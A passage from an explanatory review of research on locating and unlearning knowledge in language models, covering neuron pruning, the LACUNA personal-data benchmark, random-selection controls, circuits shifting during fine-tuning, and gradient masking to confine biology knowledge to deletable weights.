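| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In GPT2-XL, removing the neurons chosen by Activations did about as much damage to other passages as removing those chosen by Hard Concrete, but only half as much to the target passage. Dividing each neuron's score by its activity on a retain set might reduce the damage to other passages, because generally active neurons would rank lower, but Chang and colleagues didn't test this.

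The methods ranked in broadly the same order as in the test with planted sentences. This suggests that the damage from deleting neurons gives some evidence of where knowledge is stored, though it can't prove the location. Zero-out did not rank first, even though it directly measures the effect of deleting each neuron. The effects of deleting neurons one at a time evidently don't add up to the effect of deleting many together, which may be why methods that learn to mask many neurons at once did better.

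Deleting the neurons for one mailing address also damaged other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. This may be the method's error, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could find neurons specific to one of them. The memorized text was also spread across layers. When Chang and colleagues made all the deletions in a single layer of GPT2-XL instead of spreading them over 47, the target passage was damaged much less. The exception was the first layer, where the deletions also badly damaged the other passages.

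### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues built a larger test in which they knew where the knowledge was stored. They continued training two open models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal data, including email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the knowledge to remove was in a known 15% of the eligible weights.

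Boglioni and colleagues then measured whether unlearning changed the right weights. Their precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups shows a stronger sign of editing than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They measured signs of editing in several ways, such as the size of the change or how far it reversed the original learning, and used each unlearning method's best score.

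They tested three existing methods. SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization, can change any weight. AlphaEdit edits selected feed-forward layers, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train. They also tested OracleGrad, an oracle that was given the weights holding the forget set and trained only those, using gradient difference. The table gives results for email addresses. "Remembered" is the percentage of tokens the model still got right in the answers it was meant to forget.

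| Method | Remembered, 1B | Precision, 1B | Remembered, 7B | Precision, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 0.500 | 37.1 | 0.500 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 0.500 | 1.6 | 0.500 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 0.515 | 9.8 | 0.512 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 0.915 | 1.6 | 0.911 | −1.5 |

How much a model appears to have forgotten does not show whether an edit reached the right weights. SimNPO removed most of the answers but edited the right weights hardly more than any others. Even this slight difference was not specific to the forget set, since SimNPO's score in the 1B model rose from 0.515 to 0.519 when the weights for the retained people also counted as correct. In the 7B model, MemFlex and the oracle left the same share of the answers intact, but MemFlex's precision was exactly at chance.

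Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the data would come back by fine-tuning the edited models on other people's personal data, then asking about each of 100 forgotten people up to 200 times. In the main test, on email addresses, the oracle leaked the fewest people's data, SimNPO leaked somewhat more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a great deal. But on phone and licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle. MemFlex also leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model, even though its precision was at chance level. These results suggest a link between precision and lasting removal, but the link is not consistent.

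It is also unclear how much of the oracle's advantage came from knowing the location, because the oracle and SimNPO differ in their training objective as well as in which weights they change. A fairer control would apply the oracle's method to a random 15% of the weights, but Boglioni and colleagues don't report one.

Boglioni and colleagues didn't test neuron pruning, and their precision score would not suit it. Because the storage sites were single weights scattered at random, about 15% of the eligible weights in nearly every neuron belonged to the forget groups. Whichever neurons a method deleted, about 15% of the weights it changed would be correct, the same share as by guessing, so even a perfect neuron score would get a precision score of about 0.5. A suitable test seems feasible, though, because in early trials they also confined the data to whole feed-forward neurons and attention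 heads, and the models memorized it about equally well.

### Whether the right region matters

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran the control that LACUNA lacks, on a different task. They used each of three existing scores to select the top 10% of feed-forward output vectors for the TOFU questions, applied NPO to only those vectors, and compared the results with training a random 10%.

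They objected to comparing methods at a single stopping point, because one method may simply have forgotten more and preserved less than another. Instead, they blended the original weights θ_o with the unlearned weights θ_u in 20 equal steps:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_o + αθ_u, for α from 0 to 1

At each step, they measured extraction strength on the forget and retain sets, then calculated the area under the curve of retention against forgetting. A larger area means a better trade-off. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random selection scored 0.529, compared with 0.525 for WAGLE's weight scores, 0.522 for activations and 0.491 for MemFlex. The gap was larger in OLMo2-7B-Instruct, where random selection scored 0.582 and activations, the best of the three localization methods, scored 0.542.

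This conflicts with Jia and colleagues' finding that WAGLE's selection preserved much more knowledge than a random one. Lee and colleagues had changed WAGLE to score whole vectors, so they also ran it in its original form, training the top 80% of individual weights. It still did slightly worse than a random 80% (0.532 against 0.536). In two other variations, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random selection but did worse on a second measure, the amount of forgetting once general ability has dropped by 5%.

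The scores might have failed because they chose the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with a known answer:

1. Fine-tune a model on the retain set only. This is the ideal result of unlearning.
2. Choose 10% of the feed-forward output vectors at random, and teach the model the forget set by training only those.
3. Unlearn the forget set by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

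The table shows the areas, averaged over five runs. WGA is a weighted form of gradient ascent, and DPO trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know".

| Method | Llama, right vectors | Llama, other vectors | OLMo2, right vectors | OLMo2, other vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
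| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The right vectors did better in four of the eight comparisons, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama's feed-forward layers to reproduce the ideal model's outputs, training the wrong vectors worked about as well as training the right ones.

Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't require changing a fixed set of parameters. That is true of the behaviour they measured, but when they trained the other vectors, those that had learned the forget set stayed unchanged. The model must have learned to counteract those vectors' contribution or to stop using it. If unlearning means removing knowledge from the weights, this looks more like hiding the knowledge than erasing it, and fine-tuning might undo the unlearning.

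Lee and colleagues didn't test relearning, so their results don't contradict those of Boglioni and colleagues. Where an edit is made may matter little for a model's outputs immediately after unlearning but more for whether the knowledge returns. The Forget-Retain Alignment Gap also fits this view, since it uses which weights an edit changes to predict relearning. Repeating Lee and colleagues' paired experiment and then fine-tuning both models would test this view directly.

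The finding also doesn't apply directly to pruning, which depends more on choosing the right neurons than training does. Training can counteract unwanted knowledge by changing almost any large group of weights, but pruning can only remove what the chosen neurons contribute. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, deleting random neurons removed almost nothing from memorized passages, while deleting well-chosen ones removed more than half.

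Torkzadehmahani et al. (2025), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, did find localization helpful for training. They report that fine-tuning only the parameters their method marks as critical gave a better balance of unlearning and accuracy than earlier methods did. This is a weaker result than beating a random choice of parameters, since Lee and colleagues' random choice also beat several of those earlier methods.

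### Locations that go out of date

Even a correct localization may not stay correct if the model continues to train. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, studied this in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using circuits made up of whole weight matrices and the connections between them. For each connection from one matrix to another, they measured the effect I of interfering with it on the model's output. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

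distance = Σ |I_before − I_after|

The circuits moved during fine-tuning, even for questions the model already answered perfectly. In most tests, their attention components moved more than their feed-forward components. This is mildly encouraging for methods that prune feed-forward neurons, though the neurons inside a matrix can change roles even when the matrix keeps its role in the circuit.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether it helps to find a task's circuit first and train only that. On arithmetic, training the 800 components they had located worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random ones, so the benefit apparently came from changing fewer parameters. Accuracy improved clearly when they instead fine-tuned the whole model, located the circuit in the result, and trained only those components in the original model. This supports their explanation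 that the circuit they first located was out of date, though the method isn't a practical shortcut because it requires fine-tuning the whole model first.

The unlearning results were more mixed. The goal was to make a model forget either the WMDP biology questions, which depend mostly on feed-forward layers, or induction, which depends mostly on attention. Induction means continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing "Durs" as "Dursley" when the full name appears earlier. The table gives accuracy in percent, with general science questions as the retained task.

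| Components trained | Biology | Retained task | Induction | Retained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.5 | 46.7 | 12.7 | 32.4 |
| Random | 28.4 | 44.1 | 4.8 | 35.9 |
| Located | 26.4 | 45.7 | 4.5 | 36.7 |

For biology, locating the components lowered accuracy two points more than choosing them at random and preserved 1.6 points more on the retained task. Both differences are small, and 26.4% is already close to the 25% expected from guessing. For induction, the differences were smaller still. Chen and colleagues call the apparent success of localization in unlearning an illusion, because it depends on knowledge that happens to stay in place. But if the knowledge does stay in place, knowing where it is remains useful, so "illusion" seems too strong for the biology result.

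Selective pruning mostly avoids this problem because it deletes neurons immediately after scoring them, with no training in between. The scores would still go out of date if a developer reused them on a later version of the model. The developer would also need to recalculate them before trying again to remove knowledge that had returned after fine-tuning, since Lo and colleagues found that a relearned concept can move to different layers.

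### Choosing the location during training

A different approach is to decide where knowledge will go before the model learns it. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls which parts of a network learn from which data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops it into a method called Selective Gradient Masking. One can write the training step for a text d as

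θ ← θ − η · m(d) ⊙ ∇L(d)

where θ stands for the weights, η for the step size and ∇L(d) for the gradient of the loss. The mask m(d) is a list of ones and zeros. On ordinary text, every entry is 1 and every weight can change. On text about the unwanted topic, only the entries for a reserved set of weights are 1. If the gradients for three weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4 and only the third weight is in the reserved set, the first two stay as they are. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights, with no need for a score to find them.

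The original version of gradient routing masks the gradients of activations in some layers, so weights in other layers can still learn from the unwanted text. Masking the gradients of the weights themselves, in every layer, prevents this more completely, and *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that it also does less harm to the retained knowledge.

The main experiment trained a model on Wikipedia with the goal of removing its knowledge of biology. It compared Selective Gradient Masking with two versions of the natural alternative, filtering the training data. The weaker filter left out only articles classified as biology, so the model could still learn biology from articles on related subjects. The stricter one also left out articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which removed more biology but also a lot of other knowledge. Selective Gradient Masking gave a better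 trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than either filter.

The main advantage of gradient masking is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. With gradient masking, an unlabelled biology article still mostly changes the reserved weights, judging by the size of the gradients. This is probably because the gradient for a neuron's output weights is proportional to the neuron's activation. Once labelled articles have made the reserved neurons active on biology, unlabelled ones will tend to train the same neurons.

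Knowing where knowledge is stored doesn't by itself make it safe to delete. In LACUNA, ordinary text also trained the weights that held personal data, so zeroing those weights would probably damage the model's general abilities. The oracle avoided this by training the weights instead of zeroing them. For deletion to work, the rest of the network must also learn to work without the reserved part, which the training procedure in Wybitul and colleagues' entanglement study encouraged.

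Models like theirs would also provide a fair test of the forget-retain score. The reserved neurons make up 1.6% of each layer, so a perfect score would rank them all in the layer's top 2%. Scoring every neuron on biology and other text would show how many of them rank that high. This test would avoid the circularity of checking one score against another, and it would suit neuron pruning much better than LACUNA's scattered weights.

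Choosing the location in advance requires reserving a part of the model large enough to hold the knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues found that their models didn't memorize personal data reliably when each group had only 1% or 2% of the eligible weights. 5% was enough, but the models still memorized less than with unrestricted training. General ability suffered little, with most benchmark scores close to those of the original models.

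A bigger limitation is that a developer must choose the topics before training and label at least some of the relevant text. That is realistic for a laboratory that already wants to limit knowledge of, say, dangerous biology, and the extra work could be worthwhile if it makes removal more reliable. It doesn't help when someone discovers an unwanted ability later or wants to edit a model that another organisation trained. LACUNA shows that continued training can confine new information to part of an existing model, so it isn't always necessary to train from scratch. But masking new updates doesn't move what a model has already learned into one place, such as the coding ability that Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove.
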